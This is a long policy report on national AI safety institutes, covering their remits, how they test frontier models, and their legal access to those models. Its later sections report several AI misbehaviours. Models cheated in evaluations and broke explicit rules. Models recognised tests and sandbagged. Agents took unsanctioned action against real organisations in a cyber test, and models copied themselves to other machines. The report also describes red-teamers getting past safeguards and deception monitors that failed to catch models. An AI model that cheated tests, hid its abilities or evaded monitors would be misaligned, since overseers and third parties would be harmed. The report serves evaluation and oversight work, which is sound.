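Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also disliked the decision, but thought AISI already paid too much attention to risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

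### The two American renamings

In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the department described the center as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie's organisation, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed what its president called the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

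That was largely true for the testing of models. The centre kept its evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks and gained a stronger mandate to examine foreign systems. The new description omitted the work on algorithmic discrimination, which had been among the institute's first tasks in 2023. Misinformation returned in another form in September 2025, when the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and measured how often they repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Whether a model misleads its users is a societal question, but under the new remit the centre could examine it as a question about a foreign adversary.

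The second renaming began with President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". On 29 September 2026 he signed an order directing the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits and not to "acknowledge" the older terms (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The next day NIST, CAISSI's host agency, updated its general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. The page still describes NIST's activities as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards.

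CAISSI took its present name the same autumn, with no known change in its tasks. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some other federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Giella also notes that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Taken literally, the centre's name would exclude most of the models it tests. The events of 2026 that did change its work, such as the June halt to publishing its assessments, came months before the order.

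### Wider remits in other countries

Several other governments have kept societal harms in their institutes' founding texts and programmes. The Japanese institute's September 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety lists ten things for an evaluator to examine, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness and inclusion, privacy, and whether a person can explain what the system did, as well as security and high-risk uses. South Korea's AI Basic Act ties the Korean institute's work to protecting people's lives, bodies and property and to maintaining trust in a society that uses AI. When the institute opened, the science ministry listed risks ranging from the technology's limitations to misuse and loss of control.

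India's programme is further from the British model. The IndiaAI Mission, the hub of the Indian institute, has funded projects on reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining automated decisions and detecting deepfakes. CIFAR's research programme for the Canadian institute supports work on AI-generated evidence in court and on models that serve speakers of some dialects badly. In late 2024, Singapore's media development authority, which backs the university centre that serves as the Singaporean institute, organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tested models for cultural stereotypes.

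These governments probably have a practical reason to look beyond weapons and hacking. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and a country whose languages make up little of the training data needs to know whether those models work well for its citizens. Several of these states also hoped to encourage the use of AI. In *From Safety to Innovation*, Iyer (2024) expected that later institutes, especially in developing countries, might pursue the benefits of AI as well as safety.

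A wide remit is easy to write, however. The Japanese guide tells other people what harms to look for, and that takes far fewer specialists than checking each new model for them. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes AISI as the only well-resourced institute of its kind. If that is right, the UK government has told the institute with the greatest capacity to investigate societal harms to concentrate on something else.

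### Whether the case for a narrow remit holds

Ministers' statements together imply an argument for a narrow remit, though ministers have never set it out in one place. It has four premises: few people can test frontier models, the security risks are the most serious, only the state has the secret knowledge needed to test for some of those risks, and other public bodies already deal with bias, discrimination and other harms. Each premise is partly true, but some are much stronger than others.

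Skilled testers are scarce. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributes AISI's success partly to its access to talent and warns that the government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. AISI has just over 100 technical staff. If they also had to examine hiring software, benefits systems and classroom tutors, their work on weapons and hacking would presumably suffer.

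The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, drew a different conclusion from the same shortage. In *Safety first?* (2024), it argued that testing a model alone reveals little about the safety of a product built on it, because that safety depends heavily on who uses the product and where. It wanted AISI to develop tests with sector regulators, which would spread AISI's expertise more widely. It also found existing test methods especially poor at detecting effects on minorities. Improving such methods is the kind of technical research AISI does.

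AISI has good reason to set priorities. As defenders of its narrow remit can argue, an expert on pathogens would be wasted on recruitment software, and an institute that had to help every regulator would do nothing well. But this does not explain why researchers who already study how models influence people should not study discrimination.

Ministers appeal most often to the severity of the risks. Kyle wrote to Onwurah of "the most serious risks posed by the technology". Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that in October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. A pathogen could kill far more people than any biased algorithm, and nobody could reverse its release.

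Critics reply that the seriousness of a harm shouldn't be judged by its worst imaginable case alone. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that biased systems had already caused scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. In the Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for childcare benefit fraud. The Joint Committee on Human Rights adds that harms from AI can happen quickly and on a huge scale, and that already minoritised groups face the greatest risk.

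A society has a chance to notice and correct harms that recur, but it may not have that chance with a catastrophe. This is the best argument for putting security first, although it assumes that victims know what happened to them. The committee heard that people often do not know that AI is being used in ways that affect them. A job applicant who does not know that a program was used to reject her cannot complain about it.

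There is also no agreed scale for ranking these harms. The Commons business committee listed ten gaps in British policy, and put first the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and for risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a model should not go into use without further safeguards. It held that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. AISI's scientists can estimate how much a model helps someone planning a poisoning, but they have no special authority to decide how many unfair dismissals are as serious as a small chance of a poisoning. Ministers are making a political judgement when they call the harms on the security list the most serious, and Parliament ought to be able to question it on that basis.

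The strongest premise is that the state has secret knowledge, which ministers had already used in 2023 to justify a state institute. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, criticised how the British government might use this knowledge. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, did not object to the removal of bias as a topic from the remit. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the military use of frontier models, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear such systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluations kept separate from partnerships with industry.

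Kyle, by contrast, described the work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. The government's answer to Khlaaf is that cooperation gives AISI access to models. Narayan told the Joint Committee that its access before release was unparalleled anywhere in the world. Khlaaf's warning still has force, because few outsiders can check an evaluation that rests on classified material and a company's goodwill. And the premise shows only that the state must do the secret tests, not that a state institute should do nothing else. Early access would be as useful for testing whether a model discriminates as for testing whether it helps with explosives.

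The last of the four claims, that other bodies cover the remaining harms, is the weakest. Kyle pointed Parliament to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports ways of tackling bias, and to his department's work on AI assurance. Baroness Lloyd said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan also argued that equality and data protection law applies to a decision whether the organisation reached it with AI or an older statistical method, so a separate body for AI harms may be unnecessary.

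In October 2025, Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain has no regulator for recruitment, for employment or for large parts of the public sector, including the administration of benefits and tax (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). A scheme that funds new ideas does not fill that gap, since it cannot order an employer to stop. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but that none is dedicated to it and that they told the committee they lacked resources.

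Narayan's own evidence did not help the government's case. Onwurah asked him whether ministers had completed the analysis of regulatory gaps that MPs first requested in 2023. He said he had not seen an analysis that covered all of AI. He cited one gap the government had found, that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and said ministers were seeking powers to close it. He also said that a new fund would build regulators' expertise in AI and that AISI often spoke to Ofcom, the communications regulator. These conversations are useful, but AISI can tell Ofcom only about harms it has looked for.

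The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions on 14 September 2026. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), identifies a gap in the area where AISI works. Regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release, and existing law applies mainly to the organisations that use a system rather than those that design it. The committee called for an AI Bill and a single independent statutory regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval in advance.

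*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes proposed bans ranging from subliminal techniques to very powerful systems that could escape human control. The committee justified the ban on such systems by citing "very serious human rights risks", so it was unwilling to leave loss of control to the security specialists. It was also unwilling to leave discrimination to the existing regulators.

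A regulator of this kind would have the duty and the means to look for the harms AISI leaves out, which would make AISI's narrow remit much easier to defend. The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that it made no commitments by the deadline. For now, AISI sees frontier models before release but has orders to focus on harms other than discrimination, and the regulators who could act on discrimination have no power to test a model until it is in use.

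## How institutes test advanced models and what the tests can show

AISI's early access to frontier models is useful only if its staff can measure the risks that concern them. They choose a threat and design tasks to represent it. They then obtain the model, try to get its best performance, compare the result with that of people or earlier models, estimate the error, and report to the developer and to ministers. AISI followed these steps in November 2026, when it tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a company's computers on its own.

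### One test from start to finish

The testers could not let a model attack a real company, so they built a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a target. This range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps over five months and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weakness for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

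AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November, with its cyber safeguards switched off. The safeguards make the public version refuse or limit help with hacking, and testers cannot measure a model's abilities from a refusal. Removing them is part of elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. Elicitation also includes giving the model suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time.

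GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Press coverage emphasized the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months of human work, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those months building the network, not attacking it.

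AISI disclosed flaws in the test. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, as if they already had a foothold. No security team was watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show whether a model could escape detection. The range also had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. The next version will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and whether it can move around once inside.

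AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's risk framework. One criterion for that tier is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end. OpenAI published the rating on 17 November, four days after the testing ended, and released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. Neither side's account shows whether AISI's findings changed OpenAI's plans. After AISI published its results on 1 December, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

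### Question sets

A range like Zero Energy is expensive, and institutes often start with tests that are more like exams. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems but does not name them. Until then, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

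For the report's science tests, AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models' biology scores were up to 60% higher than the experts' in relative terms, or about 61% of the available marks. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the models' lead over the experts was nearly 90%.

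Claims that a model "beats PhDs" depend on the conditions the PhDs worked under. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that in an earlier round of tests, AISI gave its experts web search and up to an hour for the questions. A scientist with a week and a colleague to consult would presumably do better. Grading is another source of error, because AISI uses language models to grade many of the open-ended answers, and its researchers are still working on how to check those grades.

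The newest government-backed question set is the American benchmark DualChem. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISSI and released it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked. The questions are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests.

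Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. With 600 questions, chance alone would move a score of 50% by about four points either way, so the gap between the best models and the rest is too large to be due to chance. Scale also expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use.

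Scale's research lead said the aim was partly to study how much a model could help a novice. DualChem provides only indirect evidence of this because no novices take part. It measures whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer may be useless to a novice who cannot follow it.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train a model on them, even by accident. NIST took a similar approach in July 2026 with a separate testing programme, whose first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme grades models on exclusive data. Secrecy keeps a test valid for longer, but outside scientists cannot check whether the questions were any good.

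### Agent tasks

Many of the security risks on AISI's list involve actions rather than knowledge. To test for these, testers give the model tools and a goal and leave it to work through the steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes AISI's suite of 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the model must find a hidden string of text. In late 2023, models solved fewer than 9% of tasks at the level of an apprentice with one to three years' experience. By 2025, the best solved half of them, and one model completed an expert task for the first time. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks in the spring of 2026.

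AISI also converts such results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

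In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, a rate that would multiply it by almost three in a year. By February 2026 AISI estimated that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which would multiply it by almost six in a year. Two models released after that, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

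The February estimate is fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and results from METR, a non-profit that measures software tasks in the same way, imply 4.2 months. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also found a jump, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend.

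The figures for the newest models are much less certain because the test has too few hard tasks. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The institute therefore keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over the years, and accepts that the published number is too low.

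### Trials with people

The most direct way to test whether a model helps novices is to give it to some and not to others. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. In one AISI trial, people without a scientific background wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2.8 to 7.9.

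An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, its odds would have been one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives the other group a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The ends of the interval would give rates of 41% and 66%, and even 41% would be a serious finding.

A feasible protocol does not show that someone could complete the experiment. AISI had some model-written protocols tested in a laboratory to check its scoring, and it says that novices using a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. It did not publish numbers for those studies in the *Trends Report*. Such trials are slow, need careful recruitment and raise safety problems, and institutes have no agreed way to run them. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI asked for public comments on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards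 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Trials can also show that a risk is smaller than feared. AISI measured people's political attitudes before and after conversations with models and found that larger models were more persuasive. But when it compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the web, both groups had become better informed by almost the same amount. A model can be able to mislead voters without usually doing so, although AISI notes that other studies have found more harm than its own did.

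### Safeguard tests

Testing a model with its safeguards switched off reveals its abilities. To learn how well the safeguards protect the public, AISI leaves them on and has specialists try to get past them as a determined wrongdoer would. The specialists record how long they take to get the model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. They have succeeded with every system they have tested.

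Bypassing models' safeguards now takes longer in some areas. For two leading systems released six months apart, testers needed 10 minutes to bypass the safeguards against biological misuse on the earlier one and more than seven hours on the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That description is generous, because the figure compares one pair of systems in one of the best-defended subjects. Protection outside biology was often much weaker, and the *Trends Report* itself found that basic, widely known methods still worked on some very recent models.

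AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how strong its safeguards are. It attributes the differences in safeguards mostly to how much effort each company puts into them. This makes safeguard tests unusually useful to a government, because a company can act on a poor result within weeks. However, the tests measure only whether the model complies with harmful requests. AISI cautions that the model's answers might be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

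### How chance and weak elicitation change a finding

AISI usually has a model attempt each task ten times. It calculates the success rate for each task, then averages those rates. To estimate the error, it divides the standard deviation of the rates by the square root of the number of tasks.

Suppose a model averages 40% on a hypothetical suite of 25 tasks. Some tasks are easy for it and others far too hard, so the standard deviation is 35 points. The standard error is then 35 divided by 5, or 7 points, and the model's true average on tasks of this kind is probably between 26% and 54%. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of such tasks, the institute cannot tell whether this model requires them. Running the same 25 tasks another ten times would barely help. The testers would need about 100 different tasks to halve the standard error.

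Suppose the testers improve the model's scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools and instructions, and the score rises by ten points to 50%. The model has now reached the developer's line, though the model itself hasn't changed. A gain of this size is realistic, since two weeks of such work raised one leading model's score on AISI's cyber tasks by nearly ten points. Better scaffolding also let the model reach a given score with about 13% of the tokens.

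Running more tasks makes a score more precise, but it doesn't correct for weak elicitation. An institute with poor tools would still underestimate a model's abilities after a thousand tasks. More tasks also don't correct for too small a computing budget. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising the usual computing limits changed both how capable models appeared and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. A committee judging a reassuring result should therefore ask how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, as well as how many tests they ran.

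### Joint tests by several institutes

An institute can check its methods by working alongside another institute. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2025 the international network reported on a joint exercise that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. The exercise was meant more to improve the testing methods than to rank the models.

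In July 2026 AISI and the American centre published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The assessment appeared on AISI's website, a month after the Trump administration had stopped the centre from publishing its own. In a separate comparison the same month, AISI found that two other open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Institutes can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, but once the weights are public the developer can no longer withdraw it.

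When two institutes test a model and get the same result, they can rule out some mistakes, such as a faulty installation in one laboratory. But if they use the same tasks, both will miss whatever those tasks don't cover.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

All the errors so far make a model look weaker than it is, apart from luck and the head start in Zero Energy. Cheating makes a model look stronger, because it may appear to solve a difficult problem when it has exploited a fault in the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models in the study came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of their actions broke explicit rules. AISI ran each model 475 times, according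 to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), so the cheating was not a chance result.

In hacking tasks, it is not always obvious what should count as cheating, because a real intruder would take any available shortcut. Testers have to read what the model did before they can interpret its score. The American centre, then still called CAISI, built a tool that searches the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and AISI has released similar software.

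A more troubling objection is that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. It could hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual. If models did this routinely, the most capable ones could appear the safest, and more testing would only increase false confidence.

There is some evidence that models could recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it. Models can underperform when researchers instruct them to. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a closed test environment and tried to conceal the agent's location, but the agent still identified the institute by name. By the end of 2025, researchers had not found a model that deliberately underperformed without instruction. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests with an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and found no stated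 intention to do badly. In a few cases, though, a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

That search would have missed any intentions that did not appear in a model's written reasoning. AISI has also tried probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models but less well on a larger model doing a complicated task, partly because an honest mistake can look much like a deliberate one. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people follow what models are doing are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

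This objection applies to good results, which are the ones a government would most like to rely on. It does not make bad results less credible. If a model breaks into Zero Energy in twelve out of twelve attempts without cheating, it is capable of doing so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested.

### What a test cannot settle

Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Even without sandbagging, a model with a one-in-ten chance of completing an attack will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts with the same model is almost certain to succeed. AISI accordingly describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model can also change while keeping its name. A later version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, a second AISI range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

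Reassuring test results can quickly become outdated. When the government announced the *Trends Report* in December 2025, it said that no models in the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The test compared two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, to match what a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters. The Zero Energy test ran without internet access, which made it safer for outsiders but less like a real attack.

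Tests can overstate or understate what a model will do in ordinary use. Most people will use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on, and real companies have staff who notice intruders, but millions of users will also try things that no tester thought of. In AISI's tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models in the summer of 2025. However, the tasks were simplified, and a model in the real world would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing. The UK government said that the *Trends Report* was neither a prediction nor an assessment of current real-world risks.

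Testing shortly before release may also come too late for some dangers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and an institute that first gets access a week before launch cannot test the model before that internal use begins.

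Finally, measurement cannot establish how much risk is acceptable. AISI could report that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "Critical" threshold because OpenAI had defined that threshold. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the government had not set risk thresholds. Until the government does, AISI will often have to measure models against limits that the companies set for themselves.

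## Access to models and the case for legal powers

AISI was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release because OpenAI allowed it to. No British law required the company to provide an early version or wait for the results. Almost every pre-deployment test (an evaluation of a model before its release) that an institute has run has also been voluntary for the developer. In September 2026, AISI did not get early access to a new Anthropic model. Two months later, a committee of MPs listed the lack of a legal right to such access among the main gaps in British policy.

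### How voluntary access works

The practice began with a political understanding at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where several governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should take part in testing frontier models before and after release. They set no minimum testing period and no penalty for companies that did not take part. Politico reported in April 2024 that, among the largest developers, only Google DeepMind had given AISI anything close to pre-release access.

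Written agreements came later. In August 2024, the American institute signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic. These cover access to major new models before and after release, as well as joint research on how to test them. The institute has since made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The British government signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025. It is not legally binding and deals with investment and public services as well as security.

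Under such agreements, testers usually reach the model over a connection to the developer's computers and do not receive a copy. The agreements leave the developer to decide whether testers get a version without safeguards, as OpenAI provided for the Zero Energy test, and whether they can read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Testers who see only the answers cannot check the reasoning for signs that the model recognised the test.

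The timing of access is also a compromise. Developers adjust a model and its safeguards until shortly before release, so an early version may differ from the one customers receive, while a later version leaves little time for testing or fixes. When AISI reports a weakness, the developer may strengthen a safeguard, postpone the release or release the model as planned.

Companies take part partly because they get free testing from people who may know things about weapons and hacking that a private firm does not. A government's involvement also lends some credibility to their own safety claims. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 because it was trusted.

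If a company declines to give AISI access to a model before release, AISI has few options. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that AISI cannot compel a company to engage, and that even when it finds a serious risk, it can only advise the developer to reduce it. AISI can test the public version, but by then the safeguards are in place and everyone else has the model too. It could also complain publicly, but the company may then be less willing to share its next model.

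### The White House's request of September 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations in New York two days before the Politico report.

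A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American testers must also have received the earlier Mythos models first, and AISI still saw those before release.

The security argument has some substance. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them, and a government will naturally want to repair its own systems first. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so for each week that AISI waited, British defenders knew less than American ones.

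Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI, and it said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

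The companies also had reason to take a mere request seriously. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision after just over two weeks of publicity, and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, treats the change as a softening of the administration's stance on international safety work, but Reuters had no immediate response from Trump's representatives or either company. A month later AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which is consistent with the Telegraph's account.

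A British statute would have fixed this only in part. If Parliament had made AISI's tests a condition of releasing a model in Britain, the condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A wider power to demand access to any frontier model, wherever its developer offers it, would have forced Anthropic to choose between a British legal order and the wishes of the US government, and few companies in that position would follow the British order.

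### What the American framework asks of developers

The US government had also arranged for early access to models a few months before, through Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, and this one lets developers refuse to provide that access.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". These are companies, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a model before everyone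 else. The order does not publicly define a covered model, and there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. A White House official said talks on the next steps were under way. The announcement came weeks after AI agents broke into real companies.

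Thirty days is a maximum, but it would be more time than AISI often gets. The framework is narrower than AISI's programme because it covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, makes the final decision on whether a model is covered, not CAISI.

Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's analysis, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure premises and do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would improve the tests, but neither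 would help officials obtain a model from an unwilling developer.

On 9 October the administration moved slightly towards compulsion on a separate issue, when Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### The AI Office's legal powers

The EU's AI Office is the only member of the international network with a legal means of getting access to a company's model. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission, acting through the office, can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges them to keep and any other information needed to check their compliance.

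The office can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

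A developer that refuses access to the evaluators or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In early December 2026, four months after the enforcement powers took effect, no fine under them was publicly known. It is harder to tell whether the office has used its milder powers, because a request for documents can stay confidential.

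The EU AI Act does not make a developer wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. A regulator with the power to recall a model may therefore see it later than an institute that relies on voluntary access. When Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models in 2026, AISI received it and the AI Office did not. This is weak evidence in favour of voluntary cooperation, because the Commission had no enforcement powers yet and Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States may have mattered as much as AISI's lack of powers.

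| Jurisdiction | Access before release | If the developer refuses | Who can restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | By agreement with AISI | AISI can test only what becomes public | No body has a power specific to frontier models |
| United States | By agreement with CAISSI; up to 30 days on request under the June order | No penalty under the voluntary framework | No licensing system, though the government reportedly blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models |
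| European Union | Commission can demand access to evaluate, but release does not depend on it | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission |
| Australia (planned) | Independent assessments by the institute | The new regulator could impose penalties | Depends on legislation still to come |

### Britain's missing law and the committee's ten gaps

The British government once planned its own AI law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto, as quoted in Computing's *IT Essentials*, promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, Peter Kyle had gone further in opposition, saying Labour would replace the voluntary codes with a statute and require frontier companies to release their safety data.

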